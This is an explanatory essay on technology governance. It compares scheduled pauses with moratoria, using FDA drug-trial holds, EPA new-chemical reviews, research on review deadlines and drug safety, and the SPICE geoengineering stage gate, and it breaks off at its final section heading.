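# Scheduled pauses before deploying powerful technologies, compared with moratoria

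## What a scheduled pause is, and how it differs from a moratorium

A scheduled pause is a period of waiting or review, set in advance, that must pass before a technology moves to its next use. A new medicine or AI model, for example, stays at a certain stage until a set number of days has passed or a panel has reviewed it. The pause happens even if nobody has raised an alarm. A moratorium is a temporary stop to a whole class of activity, called by a government, a funder or the practitioners themselves because they judge current knowledge or rules inadequate. Both cause delays, and people propose both for technologies whose harms would be hard to undo. They differ mostly in when someone decides to stop and in what must happen before work can resume.

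Scheduled pauses come in two forms. A waiting period lasts a set number of days from a defined event, such as a filing or the end of an AI model's training. For example, the AI company Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. In a stage gate, the pause ends when a panel finds that the project meets criteria written beforehand.

In many places, a couple who apply for a marriage licence must wait a few days before the wedding, which is a scheduled pause. A lifeguard who clears the pool on hearing thunder is carrying out a triggered pause, because the rule was set beforehand but the stop begins only if a stated event occurs. A town council declares a moratorium when it stops issuing new permits for holiday lets until it has written rules for them. A ban, such as the one on smoking on passenger aircraft, has no built-in end.

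The word moratorium comes from the law of debt. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016), which compares twelve historical moratoria, traces it to Roman edicts by which an emperor let a debtor pay later. The paper treats being temporary as the essential feature of a moratorium and places it between consent and prohibition. Afterwards the activity may resume freely, resume under limits or be banned. *SRM Bans and Moratoria* (SRM360, 2025), a guide to the debate over reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, also distinguishes temporary moratoria from permanent bans, but adds that a moratorium is a ban in practice if the conditions for lifting it are so demanding or so vague that nobody can meet them. SRM360 puts a 2022 proposal for an international "non-use agreement" on solar geoengineering in this class, because its proponents say the duration can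 be decided later but describe no way of ending the agreement.

People often use these terms more loosely. "A moratorium, as you know, is a pause," Sanjay Khanna told a committee of Canada's House of Commons (openparliament.ca). The 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months called this a "pause", though it was a moratorium in the sense used here. The looseness is sometimes deliberate. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997), a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Cook-Deegan found that "moratorium" often stood for "a ban I don't want to call a ban". European governments, by contrast, have avoided the word. In 1999 twelve EU member states, enough to block approvals, announced that they would suspend new authorisations of genetically modified crops until stricter rules existed, and the next approval came in 2004. Most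 observers call this a moratorium. Herzog and Parson report that the official EU position is that there never was one, only a normal process of assessment by prudent governments.

### Seven design choices

Because these labels are so unreliable, it is safer to describe a stop by its parts. *What's in a Pause?* (2023), an essay from an online debate about AI policy, argues that nobody can usefully agree or disagree with a moratorium that has no details, though it also uses "pause", "moratorium" and "ban" almost interchangeably. The seven choices below, shown for the couple and the town council, supply most of the details that matter.

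| Design choice | Marriage licence (scheduled pause) | Holiday-let permits (moratorium) |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the pause | The couple's application | A vote of the council |
| What it covers | One wedding | Every new holiday let in the town |
| How long it lasts | A few days, known beforehand | As long as the rules take to write |
| Who reviews | A registrar | The council |
| What work people do in the time | Check the papers for an obstacle | Study the housing market, draft rules |
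| Exit condition: what must happen for the pause to end | The days run out | The council adopts the rules |
| Default rule: what happens if the reviewer has not decided in time | The wedding goes ahead | No permits |

Herzog and Parson treat a moratorium's scope, actors (who adopts it and whom it binds) and termination conditions as its basic characteristics. The termination conditions can be a date, an outside event, a decision procedure or a mix of these. Just Security, an online forum on law and security policy, adds whether the moratorium is binding and whether it encourages or discourages research. It also observes that people fight over duration, because those who want to prevent deployment will try to make a moratorium hard to end, while those who only want a safe space for research will ask for the lightest version, such as a fixed term.

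A stop meant to manage risk can easily be too narrow or too broad. It has to cover the dangerous activity but still allow the experiments that would measure the danger, or the people who called the stop will know no more when it ends.

Herzog and Parson regard the work that people do during a moratorium as separate from the moratorium itself. This keeps the definition simple, but their own cases suggest that the work determines much of the outcome. The European stop on crop approvals did little to settle the disputed risks, partly because many opponents had other objections or distrusted the experts, and partly because governments never acknowledged the stop as a suspension for that purpose.

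The default rule attracts the least attention of the seven, but it can turn one kind of stop into another. In the late 1970s US regulations barred federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation unless a body called the Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. On paper this was a stage gate. Then, as Cook-Deegan recounts, the board's budget went to a new presidential commission, and in 1980 the board ceased to exist. The rule stayed in force, and because the default was no funding without a review, the review stage became a moratorium on federal funding that nobody had voted for. Research continued at private centres, which used clinical fees and donations to fund it, and the federal government could neither control nor properly monitor them. Congress did not clear the way for federal money until 1993.

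The opposite default can also fail. If the activity may proceed whenever time runs out, an understaffed reviewer approves things by not responding.

### What the time is for

The most demanding reason for a pause is to learn something that could change the decision. It is also easy to test, because somebody should be able to name, before the pause begins, a finding that would lead to a different choice at the end. According to Herzog and Parson, people propose what they call risk-management moratoria when the possible harm is serious and poorly understood, existing controls are inadequate, and the activity is growing fast enough that continuing makes the problem worse. Even then, they write, a moratorium is only the first step, and assessment, rules and a later decision must follow.

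Many stops fail the test because the dispute was never about facts. Herzog and Parson call these principled-conflict moratoria. Opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its risks and would prefer a ban, but they accept a moratorium because they lack the votes to ban it. Review panels are poorly suited to such disputes. When a US panel examined human cloning, its report focused mainly on health risks to cloned people, which was not what most opponents objected to. A scheduled pause is also poorly suited to a principled conflict, because it assumes that the activity will go ahead if the review finds nothing bad. Herzog and Parson's remaining type, the bargaining moratorium, freezes a dispute over well-understood interests while the parties negotiate, as when Chile proposed in 1948 to freeze territorial claims in Antarctica for five to ten years.

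A pause can also give people time to prepare, which can justify waiting even when the reviewers expect no surprises. Regulators may need time to write rules or hire people who understand the technology. Those who will have to protect others from misuse may need it more. For example, security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly tell the maker first and publish some weeks later. They already know what the flaw is, but the delay gives the maker time to repair it before attackers read about it.

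A pause can also make room to consult the public. In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists called for a worldwide moratorium on clinical uses of germline editing, which changes DNA that children inherit, until an international framework set conditions for it. They said they were not asking for a permanent ban, according to BioCentury's *Researchers call for global moratorium, not outright ban, on germline editing* (2019). The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* defended the proposal because it would allow time to hold open discussions, create governing bodies and build a broad consensus in society, which may not happen if clinical trials come quickly. Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of the CRISPR editing method, feared that a moratorium would instead suppress open discussion. Either could happen, depending on whether anyone organises the discussion and whether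 researchers still feel free to describe what they are doing.

Finally, some people simply want to slow a process down. Herzog and Parson found cases where delay alone helped, although this seems like the weakest purpose. Research on fetal tissue became less contentious partly because scientists found sources of stem cells that did not require embryos. They suggest that the European crop dispute eased once both sides were too tired to hold absolute positions. These benefits are real but hard to plan for, so it would be rash to base the length of a pause on them.

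Practitioners may also have a motive they are less likely to announce. Supporting a temporary stop shows outsiders that their field takes its risks seriously, and it can help the field keep control of its own rules before a legislature writes harsher ones. A pause can still be useful when its supporters have such motives, but the motives are a reason to look at who does the reviewing.

### The Collingridge dilemma

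Any stop before use faces a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, attributes this difficulty to the interests that have by then gathered around the technology and want it to continue. He notes that societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up.

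A scheduled pause is an attempt to learn some of what a technology's use would reveal while the technology is still easy to change. It can yield only what people can learn before use, which varies enormously between technologies. Parson thinks the dilemma has turned out less disabling than its starkest versions imply, largely because new machines often cause familiar kinds of harm. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," he writes. If a novel factory process emits a known poison, a competent reviewer can find that out before the factory opens.

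The hard cases are those where nobody yet knows how a technology causes harm. Arie Haagen-Smit worked out in the 1950s how car exhaust forms smog over Los Angeles, and Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone in 1974. By then both products were in use on a large scale. A panel that examined cars or refrigerants before their first sale would have had no reason to look for either effect. Parson also counts technologies whose risks depend on behaviour as hard cases. The effects of smartphones on road safety or adolescents depend on how people use them, and reviewers who finish before anyone owns one can make little more than informed guesses about that.

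Another problem is how reviewers handle any remaining uncertainty. Parson cites work on fisheries by Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters, who argued that when nobody is sure how large a catch is sustainable, political pressure settles the doubt in favour of catching more. A panel reviewing a finished and profitable product will face similar pressure to approve it, which is a good reason to set the pass mark before the results come in.

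Collingridge did not rely on forecasting. The remedies that Genus and Stirling collect from his work include keeping several technical options open, so that nobody depends on one, and preferring technologies whose errors show up quickly and are inexpensive to correct. He called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where people cannot know this cost beforehand, he advised them to choose options with low fixed costs, because they lose less money if they have to reverse the decision. He also wanted scrutiny to continue after deployment for as long as debate was possible. If he is right, a review before launch cannot replace monitoring afterwards, and a launch that is easy to reverse may not need much review.

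Rules can also turn out to be mistakes, so the same advice applies to them. By the mid-1990s the United States and Germany both prevented germline gene therapy. The US advisory committee had said only that it would not "at present" entertain proposals, while German law made the practice a crime. Then a clinically defensible proposal appeared for preventing children from inheriting a disease through their mother's mitochondria. Cook-Deegan pointed out that the US committee could announce a change of policy and review the proposal, whereas the German parliament would first have to amend the law.

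### What a review is worth

An invented example, with round numbers, shows when a pause pays for itself. Suppose that a product would earn 10 units a month once launched, so that a three-month pause costs 30. There is a 5% chance that it contains a flaw that would cost 1,000. Without any review, the expected loss from the flaw is 5% of 1,000, or 50. A review that catches some share of such flaws saves that share of the 50:

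saving = chance of a flaw × share of flaws caught × cost of the flaw

| Pause | Average saving | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months, review catches 70% | 35 | 30 | +5 |
| Three months, review catches 50% | 25 | 30 | −5 |
| Three months, no review | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| Two months, review catches 50% | 25 | 20 | +5 |

At three months, the review has to catch at least 60% of flaws to be worth the wait. The benefit comes entirely from the review, so three months in which nobody looks for the flaw would lose the full 30 and save nothing. *What's in a Pause?* raises this worry about a voluntary six-month halt in AI development, which companies might treat as a "smokescreen for 'keep doing everything and delay releases slightly'". The last row shows that a mediocre review can still be worthwhile if it is quick. Adding a month here makes sense only if it catches at least another 20% of flaws,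 because each month of delay loses 10.

The sums rest on assumptions that real cases will bend. They treat the delayed earnings as lost for good, when a firm may recover some of them later. They also suppose that the developer can fix a flaw for nothing once the review has found it, and that the review never condemns a sound product. Preparation by defenders would enter the sum differently, because it lowers the cost of the flaw without anyone having to find it. If three months of preparation cut the damage from 1,000 to 300, the average saving is 5% of 700, or 35, and the pause pays with no review of the product. (The delay still does nothing by itself. Somebody has to do the preparing.)

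The difficulty of controlling a technology after launch, which Collingridge described, matters here too. If the developer could withdraw the product soon after launch, limiting the flaw's damage to 400 units, the 70% review would prevent 14 units of damage on average, and launching at once would be the better choice.

The example also leaves out who bears the harm. Parson observes that the benefits of innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and fall on everyone. A firm that would bear only 200 of the 1,000 gains 7 on average from the better review but loses 30 from the delay. Left to itself, it will launch without pausing, even though the pause would benefit society overall.

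## Waiting periods set by law for drug trials and new chemicals

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days. A company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts.

The waiting periods for drug trials and new chemicals now have opposite default rules. A trial may begin if the FDA does nothing for 30 days, but a company with a new chemical has to keep waiting if the EPA does nothing for 90 days. Until Congress changed the law in 2016, the company could have started production at that point.

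### Thirty days before a drug trial

The company or researcher responsible for a trial, called its sponsor, files an investigational new drug (IND) application. It covers the make-up of the drug, the results of animal studies, the plan of the trial and the people who will run it. The FDA tells the sponsor in writing when it received the application, and the 30 days run from that date. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect when they end, unless the FDA has ordered a clinical hold. The FDA may also let the trial begin sooner. Until then no investigator may give the drug to a human subject, and the sponsor may not even ship it to the investigators without permission. (The US government's review window for AI models has the same length.)

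A clinical hold is an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running. The FDA's drug centre reviews every new application within 30 days to look for grounds for a hold, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). If only one of several planned trials has a problem, the centre can order a partial hold and let the others go ahead.

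The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for putting a trial on hold. The FDA can hold a Phase 1 trial, the earliest stage of testing in people, if the risk to subjects is unreasonable and significant, the investigators are not qualified, the brochure that describes the drug to them is misleading or incomplete, or the application contains too little information to assess the risks. It can also hold a larger, later trial if the design clearly cannot answer the trial's question. The FDA's examples include a drug that will not stay chemically stable for the length of the trial, and a plan to dose every subject at the same time with a product that might cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction, when staggered doses would confine the harm to the first person.

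The default rule is much safer because the FDA can hold a trial for missing information. A reviewer who cannot tell whether a trial is dangerous can hold it until the sponsor supplies the data, without having to prove danger. If the FDA had to show harm within 30 days, sponsors would have a reason to submit applications with little data.

The FDA issues hundreds of hold letters a year, but its reviewers also bring about many changes without one. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA must try to settle a problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold. According to FDA guidance, these talks resolve most potential holds, particularly those over poor monitoring of patients. The FDA's comments are only advice unless it orders a hold, but sponsors have good reason to cooperate because the FDA can stop the trial.

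A hold can delay a sponsor much longer than the original wait. The FDA has up to 30 days to explain the hold in writing. The sponsor must then answer every deficiency in the letter, and the FDA takes up to another 30 days to review the answer. If the FDA orders a hold on day 30 and uses all the time it has, a sponsor that replies on the day the letter arrives still cannot begin until day 90. Most replies that require new laboratory work will delay the start further.

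A hold reverses the default rule, so the sponsor may not start or resume the trial until the FDA says so, even if the FDA is late with its review. When the FDA puts a hold on a running trial, investigators may not recruit new subjects, and patients taking the drug normally have to stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. A hold can therefore be part of a scheduled pause before a trial or a triggered pause during one.

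When the FDA revised its rules in 1987, one commenter asked it to limit its power to impose holds. The commenter accepted immediate holds where the safety and rights of subjects were at stake, but wanted every other hold to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a formal hearing. The agency replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that its procedures had to suit a process that gives reviewers little time to decide. Since a trial may begin on day 30, a hold that waited for appeals would often have taken effect after people had received the drug.

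The FDA also reverses the default from the start for one class of trial. Researchers in emergency medicine sometimes need to test treatments on patients who cannot consent. According to the 2025 text of the rules on CustomsMobile, such a trial may not begin without the FDA's written authorisation, though the FDA must still answer within 30 days. The stricter rule seems sensible because these patients cannot refuse to take part if a reviewer misses a problem.

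### Ninety days before a new chemical

The Toxic Substances Control Act has governed new industrial chemicals since 1977. A chemical counts as new if it is not on the EPA's list. Before 2016, the law required a company to submit a notice at least 90 days before making a new chemical or using an existing one in a way that the EPA had classed as a significant new use (U.S. Code, *Manufacturing and processing notices*, 2011). If the EPA took no action within the 90 days, the company could go ahead.

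Congress changed this in an amendment that became law on 22 June 2016 (Environmental Defense Fund, *Toxic Substances Control Act*, 2016). The EPA must now make one of several findings on every notice. If it finds that a chemical presents an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical. It must also act, usually by an order that sets conditions, if it has too little information or if people or the environment may face substantial exposure to a chemical made in large quantities. The company may begin production without such conditions only if the EPA finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" (U.S. Code, *Toxic Substances Control*, 2016). The EPA may not weigh costs in making this finding and must consider groups who are unusually exposed or susceptible, such as workers.

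The review period is still usually 90 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Manufacturing and Processing Notices*. In effect, Congress turned a waiting period into a stage gate, with the 90 days as a target. If the EPA misses that target, it must refund the company's fee and still make a finding, and the company must wait until it does.

| Activity | Time limit for the agency | If the agency has not answered by then |
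|---|---|---|
| New drug trial | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| Emergency trial without consent | 30 days | The trial may not begin |
| Drug trial on clinical hold | 30 days from the sponsor's full reply | The trial stays stopped |
| New chemical, before the 2016 amendment | 90 days | Production may begin |
| New chemical, since the 2016 amendment | Usually 90 days | Production may not begin |

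The default rule determines who suffers when an agency has too few staff. Under the old chemical law, the public bore the risk of anything that reviewers had no time to examine. Now companies' products wait in the queue instead. This gives companies a motive they lacked under the old rule to press Congress to fund the reviewing agency better, though they can equally press for an easier review.

The amendment also gave opponents of a chemical a finding to challenge in court, which they did not have when the EPA simply let 90 days run out. On 14 August 2026 the environmental law group Earthjustice announced that two non-governmental organisations had sued over the EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*).

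### The queue at the EPA

The EPA has struggled to keep up. In the 2025 fiscal year it received 154 notices for new chemicals and completed 135, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C's 2026 Forecast For U.S. Federal And International Chemical Regulatory Policy* (2026), so its queue grew by about 20. It made findings on 114 of the completed notices, and the other 21 were withdrawn by companies or declared invalid by the EPA. Bergeson & Campbell is a law firm that works for chemical makers, who want faster reviews, so it has a reason to emphasise delay. But it plausibly attributes the delay to the loss of senior staff. In 2025, every division of the EPA office that handles toxic chemicals lost its director, its deputy director or both, and several senior staff took offers to resign. Scientists arrived from another part of the agency, but the pace of decisions did not improve.

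The National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the backlog was slightly smaller around the end of June 2026, but predicted that the difficulties would continue. Congressional committees were considering cuts to the EPA's funding, and its authority to charge companies fees under the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it. A deadline does little to speed up reviews if the agency must make a finding on every product but cannot pay the staff to do it.

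Committees in both chambers of Congress have published draft bills that would change the review procedure itself, the House in January 2026 and the Senate in February, according to Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). Both drafts would speed up the review of certain chemicals, including those eligible for the EPA's Safer Choice programme, which identifies safer ingredients. Both would also limit suspensions, which stop the official review clock and so allow a review to last much longer than 90 days without missing its deadline. The Senate draft would let some chemicals reach the market sooner under set conditions. The Republican majorities wrote both drafts and Democrats raised many concerns, so it was also possible that Congress would only extend the fees and leave the reviews unchanged.

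Limiting suspensions would make the 90 days more predictable for companies. It would also put more pressure on reviewers who are already behind.

### What a deadline does to the reviewer

The best evidence on this pressure comes from a later stage, when the trials are over and the company asks the FDA for permission to sell the drug. In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for these reviews, and its critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the ones it rejected. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies would pay fees so the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA would finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for other drugs. Congress shortened the 12-month deadline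 to 10 months in 1997.

No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, but Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that missing them would have put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk. Once a review had missed its deadline, the FDA had much less reason to hurry, because the drug could no longer count towards the year's target. The researchers therefore expected approvals to cluster just before the deadline and become less frequent after it.

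To test this, they studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated the rate at which it approved drugs still waiting in each month of review. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the rate in month six was eight times the rate in month four. By month eight it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, the rate in month six had been unusually low. For other drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the 12-month deadline and in month 10 after Congress changed the deadline. It is hard to explain that shift by anything other than the deadline.

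Bunching would be harmless if reviewers were only finishing their paperwork sooner. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether it also made approvals less safe. The study compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs that it approved at other times. It counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if, after going on sale, the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a new "black box", the most prominent warning on a drug's label.

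The paper appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, and the FDA soon pointed out mistakes in it. Carpenter published revised figures that July, covering 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 and 226 other drugs. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of percentages. The odds ratios in the last column are calculated from those percentages. An odds ratio divides the odds of a safety problem in one group by the odds in the other, so a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

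| Version | Safety problems, approved near a deadline | Safety problems, approved at other times | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% | about 5.3 |
| July 2008 | 15% | 5% | about 3.4 |

Carpenter wrote in a 151-page memo, "I'll frankly admit that we omitted four or five of the black box warnings." He maintained that the conclusion still held and said that many such warnings were also missing from the FDA's own records. He released his data so that others could check them.

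The FDA was right to argue over individual drugs, because so few of the 314 had a severe problem that four or five warnings could change the conclusion. The revised percentages amount to about 13 drugs with severe problems in the deadline group and 11 in the other. These counts give a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 1.5 to about 8. If four of the 13 turned out to be errors, the interval would include 1, and chance alone could explain the result.

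In their 2012 paper, Carpenter and his new co-authors repeated the comparison on 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They adjusted for the disease each drug treats, its priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience with the FDA. These adjustments should partly address the objection that difficult drugs might both take longer to review and cause more trouble later. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had higher odds of a new black-box warning (odds ratio 3.27) and of a safety withdrawal (6.92). Safety alerts were also significantly more common. The odds ratio for withdrawal of one dosage form, a weaker sign of trouble, was 1.54 and not statistically significant.

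FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, who had written to the journal in 2008, disagreed again. In *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment on the 2012 paper, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that it left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. Using corrected data and their own list of confounders, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA has an interest in defending its approvals, but the objection is serious because a result that depends on a handful of drugs can easily disappear when someone corrects the data or adds a variable. Its disappearance would not prove that deadlines are harmless, because such small numbers also make a real effect hard to detect.

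A much larger study suggests that reviewers do hurry before dates that matter to them, even without a formal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. According to the NBER's summary of an earlier version, *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), they used 3,312 US applications and 4,871 drugs approved in Europe. About 15% of US approvals came in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these surges caused more hospital admissions, life-threatening incidents and deaths than those approved at other times.

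Official review targets cannot explain this pattern, because each one falls a fixed time after a company files, and companies do not seem to time their applications so that the target lands in December. The researchers also did not find that December's drugs were harder to review. They think reviewers want to finish pending work before a holiday. Their estimate of the harm, between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, is too wide to support strong conclusions. But the result supports the mechanism Carpenter proposed, with different dates and far more drugs than he studied.

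Both groups of researchers suggest that hurried reviewers approve drugs rather than reject them because politicians and companies notice a missed deadline or a low number of approvals at once, while the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear and may never be traceable to the review. Carpenter and colleagues also suggest that reviewers under pressure neglect the final stage of their work, when they settle the wording of the label and the plans for managing risk. If so, they may sometimes approve a good drug with an inadequate warning, which would fit the black-box findings. The remedy would then be to give reviewers a little more time at the end to finish the label and risk plans, without judging the whole drug again.

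None of these studies looked at the 30-day wait before a trial, where time pressure probably does less harm. A reviewer who is running out of time can order a hold for lack of information. A mistake at that stage also affects only trial subjects, while a mistake at approval can affect everyone with the disease.

### What the waits depend on and what they cost

Both procedures start by requiring the company to submit its plans and evidence to the FDA or the EPA, and the company loses time if its evidence is weak. Without this requirement, the agency would have to find out what companies were planning and persuade them to hand over their data, so its review would start late or never.

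Agency staff still have to review each file, and the EPA's queue shows that a stricter default only changes what happens to products while they wait. It cannot replace missing staff. The FDA's fees addressed this problem directly, because companies that wanted quicker decisions paid for the people who made them. The staff of the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. However, an agency that depends on fees may worry about satisfying the companies that pay them.

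The reviewer also needs the power to stop the work immediately. The FDA can order a clinical hold by telephone and send its reasons later, which is why a 30-day wait can be enough.

Finally, the waits are routine. The FDA does not have to win a public argument about a particular drug before reviewing it, as supporters of a moratorium usually must. Reviewers see many applications and learn to recognize bad ones, and companies can plan for the 30 days. A routine pause also seems less like an accusation. Exceptions, such as the EPA's exemptions for chemicals made in small volumes or with little release and exposure, also follow rules written beforehand.

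The delay is much longer for new chemicals than for drug trials. A drug trial that the FDA does not hold waits a month at most, a small part of the years it takes to develop a drug. A chemical waits at least three months, and those stuck in the queue wait an unknown number more. Some of those chemicals would replace more dangerous ones, so a slow review can prolong harm. This is presumably why both draft bills would give safer ingredients a faster route.

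Congress set deadlines for FDA reviews because drug approvals were taking too long. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patients who needed the new drugs got them sooner, but the deadlines and the extra reviewers were introduced together, so it is hard to tell how much of the 14 months each of them saved.

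If haste explains the whole difference in Carpenter's revised figures, then ten percentage points on 88 drugs comes to about nine additional drugs with a severe safety problem over 13 years. Nine drugs can do a lot of harm if millions of people take them, and Carpenter and colleagues associate the safety problems they studied with tens of thousands of additional hospital admissions, adverse reactions and deaths. They still accept that the deadlines could be worth having overall if decisions came sufficiently sooner as a result. The FDA began applying the deadlines less strictly in spring 2008.

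## The review stage in a British geoengineering project, 2011–2012

In 2011 a British panel reviewed a proposed experiment in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The panel asked whether the experiment would harm people or the environment, which is mainly what the FDA and the EPA ask about products, but it also asked what the experiment might lead to. It was satisfied that the test was safe, but the test never took place.

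The Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project studied whether particles released about 20 km up could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as particles from large volcanic eruptions do. The idea for it came out of a "sandpit" in March 2010, a workshop where researchers devise projects and funders choose some of them on the spot. Matthew Watson, an Earth scientist at the University of Bristol, led the project, and most of the money came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder. The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project* put the cost at £1.6 million.

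In the field test, a helium balloon would have lifted a hose to 1 km, and a pump would have sent about 150 litres of water up it. The work plan on the University of Cambridge website gave a flow of 3 kg a minute, so the water would have run out in less than an hour. According to The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled*, the engineers wanted to record how the balloon and hose moved in the wind. They would have checked their computer models against the data, then used the models to design a 20 km version that could deliver reflective particles.

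There would have been little for a safety review alone to examine. But the trial was also to be Britain's first field trial of climate-engineering technology, and the funders expected people to care more about that than about the water. They put a stage gate before the trial. According to a scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, they decided when they set up the project that the trial would have to wait for public engagement.

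### Five criteria

Phil Macnaghten, a social scientist, chaired the panel. Slides published by the US National Academies list its members as an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and someone from civil society. They met the SPICE team in June 2011 and judged the test against five criteria, which Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) set out in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*. (Richard Owen had designed the review process, so this is partly an account of the authors' own work.)

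| Criterion | Result in June 2011 |
|---|---|
| The team has identified the risks and can keep them acceptable | Met |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Met |
| The team communicates the nature and purpose of the project clearly | More work needed |
| The team has described future applications and impacts, and has a way to keep them under review | More work needed |
| The team has ways to find out what the public and stakeholders think | More work needed |

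The team had done well on everything to do with the balloon itself. The panel sent back the parts about the technology that the balloon might help to create and the people that technology might one day affect.

The 2013 paper draws on this experience to propose a general four-part framework for responsible innovation. Anticipation means asking early what a technology could lead to. Reflexivity means that researchers and funders examine their own assumptions and motives. Inclusion means involving people from outside the field, and responsiveness means changing course because of what they say or what the research shows. Responsiveness is the hardest to ensure, since a team can hold many public meetings and then do what it had planned. A stage gate helps because funding for the next step depends on the outcome of the review.

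### The postponement

Watson (2011) wrote on his blog that the June review panel had let preparations continue while the team consulted a wider range of stakeholders. In mid-September the team announced the test for October, although it had not yet met all the criteria. *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed Until Spring* (Fecht, 2011) reported that on 29 September EPSRC put the test off until spring "to allow time for more engagement with stakeholders".

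Environmental groups had been campaigning against the test. Physics Today's *UK geoengineering project put on hold* (2011), citing an article by Macnaghten and Owen, reports one objection, which was that research of this kind would distract politicians and scientists from cutting emissions. News reports linked the delay to the outcry, but Watson insisted that the decision came before the groups' letter arrived. The order matters because if EPSRC had stopped the test in response to the letter, the criteria written beforehand would have had little effect on the decision. Watson had a reason to play down the campaign, but his account fits the June result, in which the panel had already asked for more engagement.

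Macnaghten and Owen published criticisms of the process in *Nature* that November. They thought the funders should have had the framework ready before anyone conceived the project, and should have provided money and staff for the social research earlier. They also thought nobody should have announced a test date until the team had met the criteria. Watson broadly agreed, but said his team had needed clearer signals that a gate was coming. The early announcement seems to have been the most avoidable mistake, because it turned what would have been an ordinary unfinished review in the autumn of 2011 into a public retreat.

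### The cancellation

The test did not happen in spring either. In May 2012 Watson announced that the team had called it off, and published explanations differ on who made the decision. In Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, the team attributed it to EPSRC, which had not given the go-ahead at the gate. "It's their money," one member said. In a statement reported in Scientific American's *Canceled*, Watson presented the cancellation as the team's choice and gave the lack of rules for such experiments as one factor.

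At this review stage, the test stayed stopped by default, so EPSRC never had to reject it. The project was due to end in 2013, and the team had a fixed grant, so it could not wait indefinitely for an answer. The team carried on with laboratory work and computer models.

SPICE also faced a dispute over patents. People involved in the project had filed patent applications before it began and had not disclosed them at the sandpit. Tim Kruger of the University of Oxford, a mentor at the sandpit, knew that a colleague was looking into commercial opportunities but not that there was a patent application. "I was not very happy," he said, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012). Another mentor had seen no grounds for concern.

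EPSRC published its review in October 2012, five months after the cancellation. Geoengineering Politics' *Review Clears SPICE Project* (2012) quotes its findings that the sandpit had followed EPSRC's guidelines, that the funding decisions were sound, and that there was no evidence anyone had used their position to steer public money for their own benefit. But the review accepted that an observer could have suspected a conflict of interest. The stage gate deserves little credit or blame for this episode, because none of its five criteria covered ownership of the technology. A disclosure form at the sandpit would have dealt with the issue two years earlier at almost no cost.

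The absence of rules was a different kind of obstacle because a research team can write a communications plan or hold workshops, but it cannot create a national or international body with authority over geoengineering. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that contributors were still concerned that no dedicated, binding international framework existed. If the balloon test had required such a framework, it still could not have gone ahead.

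### Whether the gate worked

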